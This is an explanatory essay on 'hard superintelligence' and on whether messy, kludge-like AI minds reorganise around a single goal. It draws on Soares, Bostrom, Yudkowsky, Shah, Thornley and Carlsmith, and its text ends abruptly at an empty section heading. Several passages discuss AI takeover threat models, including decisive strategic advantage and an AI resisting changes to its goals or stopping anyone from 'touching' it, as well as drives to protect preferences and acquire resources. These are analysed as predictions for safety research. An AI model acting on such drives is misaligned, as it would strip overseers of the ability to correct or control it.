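# Hard superintelligence and the messy systems that may come before it

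## What "hard superintelligence" means

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in virtually every field. Most discussion of it concerns whether people could build an artificial one, how soon it would follow once machines reached roughly human ability, and whether anyone could control it. The much rarer phrase "hard superintelligence" comes from Nate Soares. The podcast Clearer Thinking introduces him as president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The phrase occurs once, in MIRI's short January 2023 text *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all"*.

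Alignment, in that title, is the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend. Soares expects that, by default, each of the first minds humanity makes will be "a pile of complex, messily interconnected kludges". A kludge is a working system built from ill-matched parts or fixes, with no clean overall design. An example is an old payroll program that programmers have patched for twenty years and that pays everyone correctly, though nobody can explain why it still works. Soares was correcting some readers who thought he believed nearly the opposite, that any practical AI would be neatly organised around one objective and the difficulty lay in getting the right objective into place.

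Soares thinks an AI that has "fully completed the transition to hard superintelligence" will have "ironed out a bunch of the wrinkles" as it reflected on itself, and will pursue a particular goal. He does not define "hard superintelligence". A reader asked him in the comments what "hard" meant, and whether what came before it would be a giant kludge that was still superintelligent. Someone else guessed that Soares meant something like the "strong superintelligence" of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, from his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

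### The likeliest reading

Bostrom's book contains two definitions that are easily confused. A superintelligence, without further qualification, is an intellect that thinks far better than humans do "in virtually all domains of interest". The comparison is with individual humans, as it was in 1997, when Bostrom wrote of an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Strong superintelligence is "a level of intelligence vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". A machine that was clearly better at physics than any living physicist, better at law than any lawyer, and so on would meet the first definition. It might not meet the second, because ten thousand good physicists working on a problem for a decade could still do better than the machine.

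The guess that Soares meant the second fits his text fairly well. One paragraph after the phrase in question, he refers to "the strongly superintelligent AI", evidently the same system at the same point in its history. By then it has reworked itself into something with a "goal slot", a separable part of the mind that holds its objective and that the rest of its thinking serves. He adds that by this point "it's not letting you touch it", which suits an intellect that outclasses humanity as a whole better than one that outclasses each of us individually. But he does not cite Bostrom, and "strongly" may be an ordinary adverb. Bostrom's term also marks a level of ability, whereas Soares is describing the end of a process.

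"Hard superintelligence" is best taken as a term for capability, close to strong superintelligence, and the single goal as a prediction about systems that capable. Two other readings fit the text less well. If "hard" meant "already organised around a goal", Soares's sentence would be true by definition, yet he plainly offers it as a substantive belief. Another commenter also disputed that a hard superintelligence needs any particular goal in its behaviour, and that objection would make no sense if the goal were part of the meaning. "Hard" might instead echo "hard takeoff", the common name for a very rapid rise from human-level AI to superintelligence, but nothing in the text concerns speed.

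Other writers make a similar division between the first superintelligences and later ones. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith counts safe access to the main benefits of superintelligent agents as a solution, and says this solution doesn't have to carry over to "yet-more-superintelligent AIs".

### Three forms of superintelligence

Both of Bostrom's definitions concern what an intellect can do and leave open how it is built. He distinguishes three forms. Katja Grace, a researcher who ran an online reading group on the book in 2014, summarised them in *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller interacting intellects, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in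 practice, much as humans can do work that other animals cannot.

The forms suit different tasks. In Grace's example of finding a fact on the internet, a person who ran at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner. Ten ordinary people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one, unless they found a clever way to divide the search. A collective needs tasks that can be divided, and it loses time to communication between its members. Bostrom nevertheless thinks each form could eventually build the others, so all of them could indirectly do the same things even though they differ in what they can do directly.

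The collective form complicates the definitions because humanity as a whole already outperforms any individual human in virtually every domain, and a large company does so in many. By that standard, superintelligence would have existed for thousands of years. Bostrom therefore requires a collective superintelligence to vastly outperform today's collectives. The definition of "strong superintelligence" has a related problem, because "contemporary humanity" could mean humanity in 2014 or humanity when the machine arrives. If it means the latter, the threshold rises as AI improves, because good AI tools make people collectively more capable.

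People disagree about how much a collective can gain just by growing. Bostrom imagines a planet so populous that, at one Newton or Einstein per ten billion people, 700,000 of them would be alive at once, and he expects discoveries there to come very quickly. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* doubted this. Using four lists of significant advances, he had found that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, so the total stayed roughly flat even though the number of scientists grew enormously. He thought the cause was organisation, since a field can absorb only so many new ideas. A physicist in the same discussion attributed the decline to harder problems. The first graphene experiment won a Nobel Prize and was simple enough that many laboratories could have done it. A few years later, a publishable result required stacking pristine sheets of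 graphene and boron nitride, placing wires at exact points on the stack and then destroying the surface underneath.

These explanations fit the same curve but have different implications for machines. The curve is also weak evidence, because it counts famous advances, and the number that can become famous may be fixed. An AI collective might overcome limits of organisation, because its members could be copies that share memories and goals. Such sharing would not help in the same way if new problems are simply harder than earlier ones.

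### Takeoff, and why its speed leaves the end state open

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom calls it fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. Others use these terms more loosely. In one long online thread, some participants called a takeoff of a few years slow and others called it fast. One participant asked whether an economy that doubled in sixteen years, then eight, then four, then two was taking off in decades or in years.

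Behind the categories stands a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into making the system smarter, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. If both stay constant, intelligence rises in a straight line. Bostrom expected a change at what he called crossover, after which the system drives most of its own improvement. If optimisation power is proportional to the system's intelligence from then on and recalcitrance stays constant, growth becomes exponential. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and the line is straight again. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely and did not rule out a slow one.

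The online primer *Superintelligence FAQ* gives an example of the slow case. AI reaches average human intelligence in 2070 and Einstein's level in 2120. By 2190 it has an IQ of 340, which puts it as far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond a village idiot. (IQ scores rank people against each other, so 340 is illustrative and couldn't be measured.) The whole climb takes 120 years, at about two IQ points a year. People see it coming decades ahead, and for fifty years after AI reaches the human average, the cleverest people are still cleverer than the machines.

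By 2190 the machines would be superintelligent in Bostrom's first sense, though perhaps not yet in his second. The slow pace gives no reason for progress to stop there. If it continued at two points a year for another few centuries, the machines would at some point outclass humanity as a whole, unless they reached some limit first. That would be a hard superintelligence, produced by about as slow a takeoff as anyone has proposed. A slow takeoff does make the earlier stages last longer, so if the first superintelligences are kludges, people could live alongside them for generations.

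### An objection to the thresholds

One participant in the thread on takeoff thought that Bostrom had chosen the wrong markers and that strong superintelligence was an odd place to draw a line. On this view, "superintelligence" is too high a bar for judging when AI starts to matter, because a system could begin to transform research well before it beats the best human in nearly everything. The participant also thought it was too low a bar for judging when one system can no longer be stopped. They proposed asking instead whether a system can match the technical abilities of an average human engineer in at least one messy, real scientific field, and whether it is strong enough to prevent anyone from deploying a competitor.

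The second test is close to what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. How large a lead is enough depends on the circumstances. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have allowed world domination in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Domination may also be harder than destruction, because the dominant party may have to be safe from every existing and future attack.

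It is unclear whether history contains an example. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, put the question to her reading group, and one member proposed the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where a few hundred men twice took a large empire. Others replied that the Spaniards had hostages, epidemics and many local allies to help them. This objection is weaker than it looks because, as Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in the same discussion, an AI that took over the world would probably have human allies too, and the result might look like a war between human factions that somehow ended with the AI in charge. The member who proposed the conquests also suggested the American atomic monopoly of 1945. The case against that example is stronger, since the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated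 the world that way, no small group inside it could easily have done so.

One estimate in the discussion was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, noted that even that would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant thought this was the wrong comparison, because a project need not outproduce everyone if it can steal or disrupt its opponents' ability to coordinate.

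The objection seems right about deciding when to worry. A laboratory or a government would want to know about the scientist-level system and the unstoppable one, and could ignore where the "strong" line falls. The objection is weaker against Soares's sentence, which is about how a mind is organised once it is very capable. However, his aside about a machine that won't let you touch it is a claim about strategic position, and an AI could reach that position early. If a superintelligent kludge had a decisive strategic advantage, nobody would be able to intervene while it sorted itself out.

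### Three kinds of mess

"Kludge" and "mess" cover at least three different things in this debate.

- A *composite system* is one that someone has assembled from separate models, tools and programs.
- A *tangled mechanism* is a single model whose inner workings are many overlapping heuristics, or rules of thumb.
- *Inconsistent goals* are a matter of behaviour: no single stable objective describes what the system does.

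The last of these is easy to recognise when it is missing. In a discussion under the Effective Altruism Forum copy of So8res (2023), *Alignment is mostly about making cognition aimable at all* (So8res is Soares's username), his MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger gives a useful test case. An AI sets out to make a lot of water and then learns that water can contain ordinary hydrogen or its heavier form, deuterium. It might decide that it wanted heavy water all along, or settle on 90% heavy water and 10% light. Or one part of it might favour heavy water and another part light, so that it keeps undoing its own work. Only the AI that undoes its own work has inconsistent goals. A single objective can describe the 90/10 split, even though it looks like a compromise. Doubt about a goal isn't inconsistency either, and an AI that puts off irreversible steps until it knows which kind of water it wants is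 being careful.

A firm is composite by construction. Grace uses the example of the American retail chain Target. When somebody steals chewing gum from a shop, the firm reacts only as fast as the employee near the door, because any firm-level planning went into procedures and incentives months earlier. A firm can be composite without being tangled or having inconsistent goals if its procedures are in a manual that any new manager can read and one measure, such as profit, accounts for most of what it does. This applies to the firm as a whole, not to its individual employees. Plenty of real firms are messy in all three ways.

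A language model is a network that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Without tools, it is a single object. Nobody designed separate parts of it for grammar and geography, and if it works through overlapping heuristics, as many researchers think, it is a tangle. But as long as it only predicts text, one objective, minimising prediction error, describes its behaviour. It can become messy in other ways later. Developers usually put the model inside a harness, software that supplies its tools, memory and control flow, and the result is a composite system. If the finished assistant argues for or against a policy depending on how the user phrases the question, it also begins to look inconsistent.

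Humans are the example of inconsistent goals. A smoker throws the packet away in the evening and buys another in the morning. The smoker is one person with one brain, not an assembly of separate agents like a firm. The brain is surely tangled too, so the human case is less pure than the other two, but a system doesn't have to be tangled to have inconsistent goals. A program that built a wall on even days and knocked it down on odd days would show the same pattern, even if it were only ten lines long and anyone could read all of it.

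Soares's "spaghetti-code mess" is a tangled mechanism, and the tensions it has to resolve are inconsistent goals. He does not discuss composite systems. He expects a hard superintelligence to be oriented around a particular goal "at least behaviorally", but only guesses that its architecture will end up clean as well. A hard superintelligence with a hopelessly tangled architecture would therefore disprove his guess but not his main prediction. A thousand separate programs that reliably served one goal would also be consistent with that prediction. Even at the messy stage, he thinks that if a system can force the future into some narrow band of outcomes, it will usually be reasonable to talk as if it were pursuing some objective.

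### The stages before the end state

The list below puts Bostrom's thresholds and Soares's prediction in a single rough sequence. Crossover could come later than shown if people kept contributing most of the work. A decisive strategic advantage has no fixed place in the sequence because it depends on what rivals have at the time.

1. AI that beats people at many tasks and fails at others.
2. Roughly human-level AI, at which takeoff begins; on Soares's account it is a kludge.
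3. Crossover, after which the AI's own work drives most of its improvement.
4. Superintelligence in Bostrom's first sense, better than the best individual humans at virtually everything and possibly still a kludge.
5. A single AI system as capable as human civilisation as a whole.
6. Strong superintelligence, the probable meaning of "hard", which Soares expects to have organised itself around a goal.

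## The view that a messy mind reorganises itself around a goal

Soares expects the first powerful minds to be kludges and a hard superintelligence to have one goal, but he hardly explains why. He warns at the top of *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all"* that he isn't arguing for its points. The reasons have to come from the comments beneath it, older essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky (MIRI's co-founder and Soares's co-author), and *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 case that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction. Together these sources give an argument of roughly six steps.

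1. Training produces a working tangle with no goal slot.
2. The tangle becomes able to examine its own goals and reasoning, and does so.
3. Its parts pull in different directions and waste effort.
4. One part gets the upper hand, or the parts merge and pursue a compromise.
5. What remains behaves as if it had one goal.
6. By then it has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal, and the ability to do so.

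MIRI expects AI minds to be messy because developers grow AIs rather than design them. Developers write a learning algorithm, and the algorithm builds the network. It tends to find simple solutions that are just good enough and then add to them. Similarly, natural selection favoured only reproduction, but it gave humans a taste for sugar and fat, which served reproduction well until people invented junk food. MIRI expects AIs to acquire drives that are equally unreliable stand-ins for what their developers trained them to do.

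Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who took part in the discussion, expects a messy system to start reflecting on its own workings without being told to, because doing so helps with nearly any goal. For example, a system that mostly tries to finish engineering projects might find that another of its habits keeps delaying them.

The last step depends on how an AI would judge a change to its goal. If it is trying to get a ball up a hill, it will judge the change by whether the ball still gets there. An AI that wanted something else would probably leave the ball at the bottom, so the present AI has a reason to resist. (Whether people could usefully step in earlier, while it is still a mess, is a separate question.)

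Soares's worry about AI does not depend on all six steps. He introduces the prediction about the end state with the words "separately and independently". If an AI remained a kludge forever, its developers would still have a powerful mind they could not aim, which he regards as most of the alignment problem.

### What the parts gain by merging

Rob Bensinger's water-making AI, whose parts disagree about whether heavy or light water is the real thing, shows why the parts might stop fighting. In one version, the heavy-water part is in charge on Mondays and Tuesdays and the light-water part on the other five days. To use invented numbers, suppose the AI can do 100 units of work a day, and each unit makes or destroys one tonne of water. In its two days, the heavy-water part destroys 100 tonnes of light water and makes 100 tonnes of heavy water. The light-water part then spends 100 units destroying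 the heavy water and 400 making light water. From the second week on, the AI does 700 units of work a week but gains only 300 tonnes of light water and no heavy water.

If the parts keep their days but stop destroying each other's water, the AI makes 500 tonnes of light water and 200 of heavy each week. Each part gets 200 tonnes more than before. The truce saves 400 units of work that had been wasted, half on destroying water and half on making water that the other part would destroy. Making five tonnes of light water for every two of heavy is a single goal, so an AI that kept to the truce would already behave as Soares predicts.

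The fight could also end with one part disabling the other for good. If the light part managed this, it would get 700 tonnes a week. Suppose a failed attack returns both parts to the old feud with no other loss. The light part then does better on average by attacking than by agreeing to the truce if its chance of success is above one half. The heavy part gets nothing from the feud, so it does better by attacking if its chance is above two in seven. Bensinger thinks that in many cases one part would win, and that otherwise they would tend to merge.

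The benefit also depends on what the parts value. The sums above are for parts that are indifferent to the other kind of water. If each part disliked a tonne of the other's water exactly as much as it valued a tonne of its own, the truce would be worth nothing to either. The heavy part would score minus 300 a week with or without it, and the light part plus 300. The parts therefore have a reason to merge only if both can gain from a truce. Most pairs of drives probably can, since few are exact opposites, but this is an assumption about what training produces.

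### Behaviour and architecture

Soares uses the word "efficiency" to describe how a hard superintelligence would behave. MIRI calls an agent efficient if an observer cannot predict its mistakes. The agent may be imperfect, but the observer can't point to a better way for it to achieve its goal. Anyone who plays against Stockfish, the leading chess program, is in this position, and can explain its moves as attempts to win without knowing anything about its code.

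He guesses that the mind's architecture would end up "cleanly-factored", though without "a single point of failure, goalwise". Presumably he means that the mind would store or check its goal in several places, so that damage to one would not change what the whole system pursued.

A reader asked Soares whether by "goal slot" he meant a temporary slot or a permanent one. A temporary slot holds whatever the system is trying to do at the moment. When a robot walks, for example, "left foot forward" goes into the slot and the limbs coordinate around it. A permanent slot sits at the top of the hierarchy, and nothing below it can change its contents. The reader expected AIs to have temporary slots, which are a natural way to coordinate many components, but doubted that they would have a permanent one while people could still alter their goals. A mind with only temporary slots could be well organised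 and still have no lasting goal. Soares's behavioural claim requires the temporary goals to add up to something consistent over the years, though it doesn't require a permanent slot.

### The diamond maximizer

The diamond maximizer problem is to design an AI that makes as much diamond as possible. Diamond is carbon in a particular crystal structure, so designers don't have to settle any ethical questions first. Soares uses the example to draw attention to the remaining problem of aiming a mind at a target.

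People often respond to Soares by proposing a training scheme, such as rewarding an AI each time it produces a diamond in a simulated workshop. He replies that, for all they know, this would make the AI care a little about diamonds in some contexts, adding one more kludge to a mind already full of them. When the AI later reflected on itself, that care might or might not survive. Soares wants a method for building a mind whose thinking as a whole serves the diamond goal and continues to serve it after reflection.

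One reader objected that people can already point powerful cognition at a target, since chess programs play chess extremely well. Another answered that a chess program models only chess. It is much harder to make a mind that understands the world, including its operators and the electricity supply, but still cares only about chess.

A different reader had thought the hard part was making diamonds the goal, and that an AI with any consistent goal at all would be simple to specify with infinite computing power. Someone then asked for a version without infinite computing power, because the first general AIs will probably come from whatever method works efficiently, such as deep learning, even if it is hard to control. Soares worries about that case too, so a solution that needs infinite computing power doesn't help him much.

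A commenter and the person replying also disagreed about whether anyone should try to solve the problem. The commenter thought an AI aimed at something definite would be more dangerous than an equally capable one that wasn't, and that people would keep giving it more ambitious "limited" goals until one went wrong. The person replying thought that being able to aim an AI of roughly human ability would give people time for further alignment work.

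### Money pumps and coherence

Yudkowsky has a more general reason to expect a capable mind to become consistent. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), he argues that an agent whose preferences are inconsistent will, in some situations, give up something it values and get nothing for it.

Suppose someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. They have a mushroom slice. They pay a cent to swap it for pineapple, another to swap that for onion, and a third to swap the onion for mushroom. They are back where they started and three cents poorer. If they begin with $30 and trade once a minute, the money runs out after fifty hours. Philosophers call this a money pump. Yudkowsky charges only for the first swap, but the person still loses a cent each time round. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, has a version with cities. Someone who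 prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will keep taking taxis from one city to the next.

No set of numerical scores can describe such preferences, because onion would have to score higher than itself. Any of the six consistent rankings of the three toppings stops the loss, and the argument gives no reason to choose one over another. If the pizza eater drops one of the three preferences, any of the toppings can come out on top, depending on which preference is dropped. This is a small example of Soares's claim that a kludge's final behaviour is sensitive to the details of how it reflects.

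The same reasoning applies to quantities as well as rankings. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator, Robert, who has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If Robert pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one child and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could have saved more people for less money. Robert can avoid such mistakes only if his choices fit some constant price per life, leaving aside options too large for his budget. He need not have a price in mind, and may find the idea repulsive. Yudkowsky says explicitly that the argument is only about outward behaviour, and Soares limits his prediction in the same way.

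When outcomes are uncertain, the corresponding quantity is expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose someone values an orange at two apples and a plum at half an apple. A friend offers to take one apple from them, toss a coin, and give them one orange for heads or three plums for tails. The coin toss is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75 apples, which is more than the one apple they give up, so they should accept.

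Yudkowsky concludes that powerful optimisation should remove any inconsistency that humans could easily find, because a system that can also find it would benefit from fixing it. He admits that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. A superintelligence might therefore act inconsistently on problems that are too hard for it, but it would still look consistent to people.

Omohundro had earlier described "basic AI drives", tendencies he expected in advanced AIs of almost any design. They include making their preferences consistent, protecting those preferences from change and acquiring resources. If he is right, nearly any sufficiently capable system would take steps two to six, whatever it wanted at the start.

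### What the theorems leave open

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has argued that none of this shows that a superintelligence must pursue goals. He points out that one can describe any behaviour at all as maximising expected utility. Take a robot that does nothing but twitch, and give it this utility function:

U(h, a) = 1 if the robot would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The robot gets maximum utility at every step by doing what it was going to do anyway. Nobody can money-pump it, because it doesn't mind losing anything. So an agent that maximises expected utility could be a ruthless planner or a twitching robot.

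The trick works because the utility function is defined over the whole history, including the agent's own actions. One could defend the pizza eater in the same way, by supposing that they enjoy histories in which the pizza goes round in a circle and are willing to pay three cents for one. To get from consistency to goals, the argument needs a further premise, that the AI cares about how things turn out. Yudkowsky answers that training supplies this premise, because developers grade a system on its results and a system that runs in circles gets poor results. That is reasonable, but it is an empirical claim about training and not part of any theorem. Shah himself thinks that people will probably build goal-directed AI, and denies only that this follows from the mathematics.

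Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that there is still a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, by which she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Shah's robot is a weak counterexample to Soares in any case, because the kludges Soares describes do want things. Each half of the water-making AI already cares about an outcome and loses from its conflict with the other half. The pressure doesn't guarantee that a system will become goal-directed, though, and it might be weak where the losses are small.

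A different objection comes from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who writes as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems*. He went through the theorems that people usually cite and found none which establishes that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk choosing something worse by its own lights. The best known is the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. An agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they meet four conditions:

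- *Completeness*: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, mixing both with the same chance of Z does not change that.
- *Continuity*: if Y ranks between X and Z, some gamble on X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble on them is worse.

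The theorem is not about money pumps or losses. Other results are, but they either restrict an agent's beliefs but not its preferences, or assume that its preferences are complete.

Completeness is the condition Thornley thinks an advanced AI could do without. Suppose you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it. It probably wouldn't, in which case you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. There is a money pump for people with such gaps. You swap the egg for the album, then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. You have no objection to either swap, but you end up a dollar worse off than when you started.

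Thornley's simple remedy is never to choose anything worse than an option you have already turned down. If you have traded the egg for the album, you keep the album when offered the egg minus a dollar. He proves that this policy protects an agent from every money pump of this kind and never makes it act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades. The policy would also stop the pizza eater from taking back the mushroom slice after losing money, but only by making them refuse a trade they prefer, since they want mushroom more than the onion they are holding.

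In the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader thought Thornley was wrong and needed a stronger case against completeness and against other ways of building such arguments. Part of the disagreement is about what "coherence theorem" means. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an entry on a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, also uses the term for results that translate a consistent pattern of choices into a mathematical form, such as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. But Thornley's main point holds under either definition, because a mind can have gaps in its preferences and still avoid wasting anything.

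The water-making AI could therefore finish reflecting without merging its preferences into one complete ranking. It might have a gap in its preferences between heavy and light water, make some of each, and follow Thornley's policy so that it never undid its own work. An observer would see steady production of water and might well call that a goal. Soares's behavioural prediction could then be true even though the AI did not maximise expected utility, but the attempt to derive that prediction from mathematics fails.

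MIRI also argues, without using the theorems, that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behaviour. A system that carries out a large engineering project has to anticipate obstacles, change its plans when they fail and keep going. In early 2025, MIRI noted that people who found ChatGPT not very goal-oriented also found it bad at long tasks, and thought the two were connected. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, was better at planning and also more tenacious.

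This supplies the premise that Shah found missing, since developers want AIs that achieve long-term results and select for them. But it doesn't establish everything Soares predicts. An assistant could pursue each task relentlessly and take up an unrelated one the next morning. It would have a very effective temporary goal slot, and perhaps no permanent one. Stockfish, MIRI's example of persistence, has only had one task, so it isn't evidence of what happens to a system with thousands.

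### Where reflection leads

Byrnes accepts that an AI would reflect, but he is unsure about the result. If most of its kludges push towards some outcome X, he predicts that after it reorganises itself, "maybe this AGI will wind up pursuing X, or maybe not, I dunno". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the range of human abilities.) He wondered whether Soares was deliberately considering the worst case.

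Soares said he wasn't, and that the disagreement depended on what it meant for kludges to push towards X. If it meant something demanding enough, he might agree that the AI could end up pursuing X, but he thought such an AI would be hard to build. If the push came from ordinary training, he thought the AI would very probably fail to optimise X after reorganising itself. He also saw more ways for reflection to go wrong, because one badly placed kludge could spoil the outcome.

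Byrnes then explained that his uncertainty applied to the best plan he knew for a system that learns a model of the world and plans with it to obtain reward. He expects advanced AI to come from roughly this sort of learning algorithm. He would probably be very pessimistic too if the training were naive. So the two disagree less than they first appeared to, and mostly about whether a careful design can make the final goal predictable.

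Soares also put a limit on his confidence in claims such as the one that a reflecting AI would abandon X: "You can maybe get one nine here; I doubt you can get three." One nine means 90% confidence, and three nines mean 99.9%. He added that his high confidence in disaster comes instead from the many separate ways he thinks there are to fail. If a project faced five independent dangers, each with a 50% chance of being fatal, it would survive all five about 3% of the time.

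Byrnes also denies that a hard superintelligence with stable views about itself needs any particular goal in its behaviour, and Soares's replies do not address this. Shah's argument suggests how Byrnes could be right. An AI might care mainly about how it acts, for instance about following its operator's current instructions. It could be entirely consistent in this while its effects on the world varied with the instructions. A money pump would give it no reason to change unless it also cared about the money. Whether training would produce such an AI, and whether the preference would survive reflection, is as uncertain as the fate of X.

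Another commenter questioned whether such a system would reflect at all, since a sufficiently kludgy system will not build or redesign an AI unless one of its kludges inclines it to. If it does reflect, the commenter thought the outcome would depend on how much it favours simple goals. For example, a pile of kludges might mostly make diamonds but also do other things. If it strongly preferred simplicity, it might conclude that making diamonds was its real goal and become a pure diamond maximizer. Otherwise, it would probably settle on a complicated goal in which diamonds were a large part.

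Byrnes replied that developers can't simply put such a preference in or leave it out. The system's kludges will direct its reflection, so developers would have to guess whether a "simplicity kludge" had emerged and whether it would be active at the right moment. He thinks influencing the process would be hard but not impossible. Whether the system prefers simplicity may not matter much for Soares's prediction, since a complicated goal is still a goal, but it matters a great deal for predicting which goal the system will have.

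PabloAMC, commenting on the copy So8res posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubted that the process would ever finish. He noted that humans, the only general intelligence so far, remain uncertain about what they want, and he thought this was because goals refer to abstractions. Someone who wants people to be happy has to decide whether more dopamine makes a person happier, what counts as a human, and whether a larger brain could be happier than a small one. Each answer may change as the person learns more. An AI whose goal was to do what some human had meant might never reach a fixed version of that goal.

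Bensinger answered that Soares only expects capable agents to stop undoing their own work, and that they may go on refining their goals. He added that an outsider often can't distinguish a change of goal from a change of belief. Suppose an AI gives a value of 1 to whatever it really wants, and is 90% sure that this is heavy water. Heavy water then scores 0.9, the same as it would if the AI had no doubt about what heavy water was worth and valued it at 0.9. This defends the behavioural claim well but also weakens it. An AI that keeps reinterpreting "happiness" for a thousand years has a particular goal only in a loose sense, and might behave completely differently at the end than it did at the beginning.

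### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their view for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *jdp reviews IABIED*, the whole third chapter argues for a behaviourist definition of "want", under which an AI wants an outcome if it reliably steers towards it, whatever happens inside the AI. Soares made the same restriction to behaviour in 2023. It lets the book discuss what an AI wants without assuming that the AI has feelings or a goal slot. jdp thought this an odd use of a chapter in a book about an emergency.

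*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises the book for its lack of evidence. It describes the book as a set of vague theoretical arguments illustrated with parables, with one of its three parts entirely a story about a fictional AI called Sable. The criticism is partly justified for the argument about reflection, which rests on thought experiments about pizza and water. Nobody has yet seen a messy system turn itself into a superintelligence with one goal, although researchers can measure how consistently existing models behave.

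*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* disputes the practical conclusion. Image classifiers make mistakes that no human would, yet they are reliable enough for many real uses, even on pictures unlike those in their training. A more powerful system with a messy set of strange drives might likewise behave well enough. The essay is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, but it also warns that relying on such an AI to refuse power over humans is extremely dangerous.

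Byrnes also reviewed the book. *More reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports that he agreed with about 90% of it and disputed some steps in the reasoning, but thought the conclusions had more than enough support without those steps.

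## The view that a superintelligent mind can stay a tangle

Soares expects a very capable mind to untangle itself, but several writers doubt that it has to. Humans are the cleverest animals on Earth and still break their resolutions, and a machine might be much more capable than humans and similarly inconsistent. The modest version of this view is that the mechanism stays tangled, while a bolder version, which is much harder to defend, adds that the goals stay inconsistent too.

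### Clean and messy goal-directedness

Joe Carlsmith's *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness* describes two ways a mind could pursue goals. A clean mind's goal is separate from its "goal-pursuing engine" (its picture of the world, ability to plan and other skills), so the goal can be replaced and the same engine will pursue the new one. In a messy mind, goal-directed behaviour comes from a tangle of habits, impulses and desires triggered by particular circumstances, and it is hard to say which parts are goals and which are skills or beliefs.

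Carlsmith uses two men applying for a job on a factory farm to illustrate how motives and abilities can mix. Bob is a soft-hearted animal rights advocate who wants to give his wages to animal charities. Fred cares about neither the animals nor the money, but loves doing the farm's work efficiently. They are equally intelligent and fit, but Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob will be gentler when he pushes animals into cages and his own horror will distract him. With a clean mind, Bob could direct all his ability at the job and match Fred. But his compassion affects what he notices and how he moves as well as what he wants, so he can't set it aside. Carlsmith adds that plenty of people do good work for reasons other than the work itself, such as spies in governments they despise.

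Carlsmith links messiness to being "sphex-ish", a word taken from the digger wasp *Sphex*. In the traditional story, the wasp leaves its paralysed prey outside the burrow, goes in to check it, and comes out to drag the prey in. If an observer moves the prey a few centimetres while the wasp is inside, the wasp drags it back to the entrance and checks the burrow again, and may repeat this dozens of times. Sphex-ish behaviour seems to serve a goal, but it depends on brittle rules that stop serving the goal when circumstances change a little. Carlsmith treats this as a matter of degree and puts humans somewhere in the middle, because they can plan for a task they have never seen before but also find themselves taking a cookie from the jar without having decided to.

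### Why limited resources keep heuristics useful

A bond trader who knows the right rules of thumb will often do better than one who reasons through every trade, although the same rules would work badly in cryptocurrency. The rules help because reasoning takes time and the bond market stays fairly similar from day to day. Carlsmith thinks that every mind worth discussing, "even very advanced AIs", will have bounded resources and experience of a limited range of environments. He therefore expects AIs around or somewhat above human level to remain sphex-ish to some extent. He doesn't extend the prediction to an intellect that outclasses humanity as a whole.

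The argument seems to extend some way above human level. A mind a thousand times faster than a human trader could reason through each trade in the time a human takes to glance at it, but it would be trading against other fast machines, and time spent on one trade would not be available for the next. The chess program Stockfish plays far better than any human. No computer can follow every line of play to the end of the game, so Stockfish looks some moves ahead and then uses a trained neural network to estimate who is winning. On a faster computer it looks further ahead, but it still needs the estimate.

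Limited resources are a good reason to expect a tangled mechanism, but not to expect inconsistent goals. For example, the chess engine Stockfish makes its estimates with learned rules of thumb, and they all serve the single aim of winning.

### The hot mess theory

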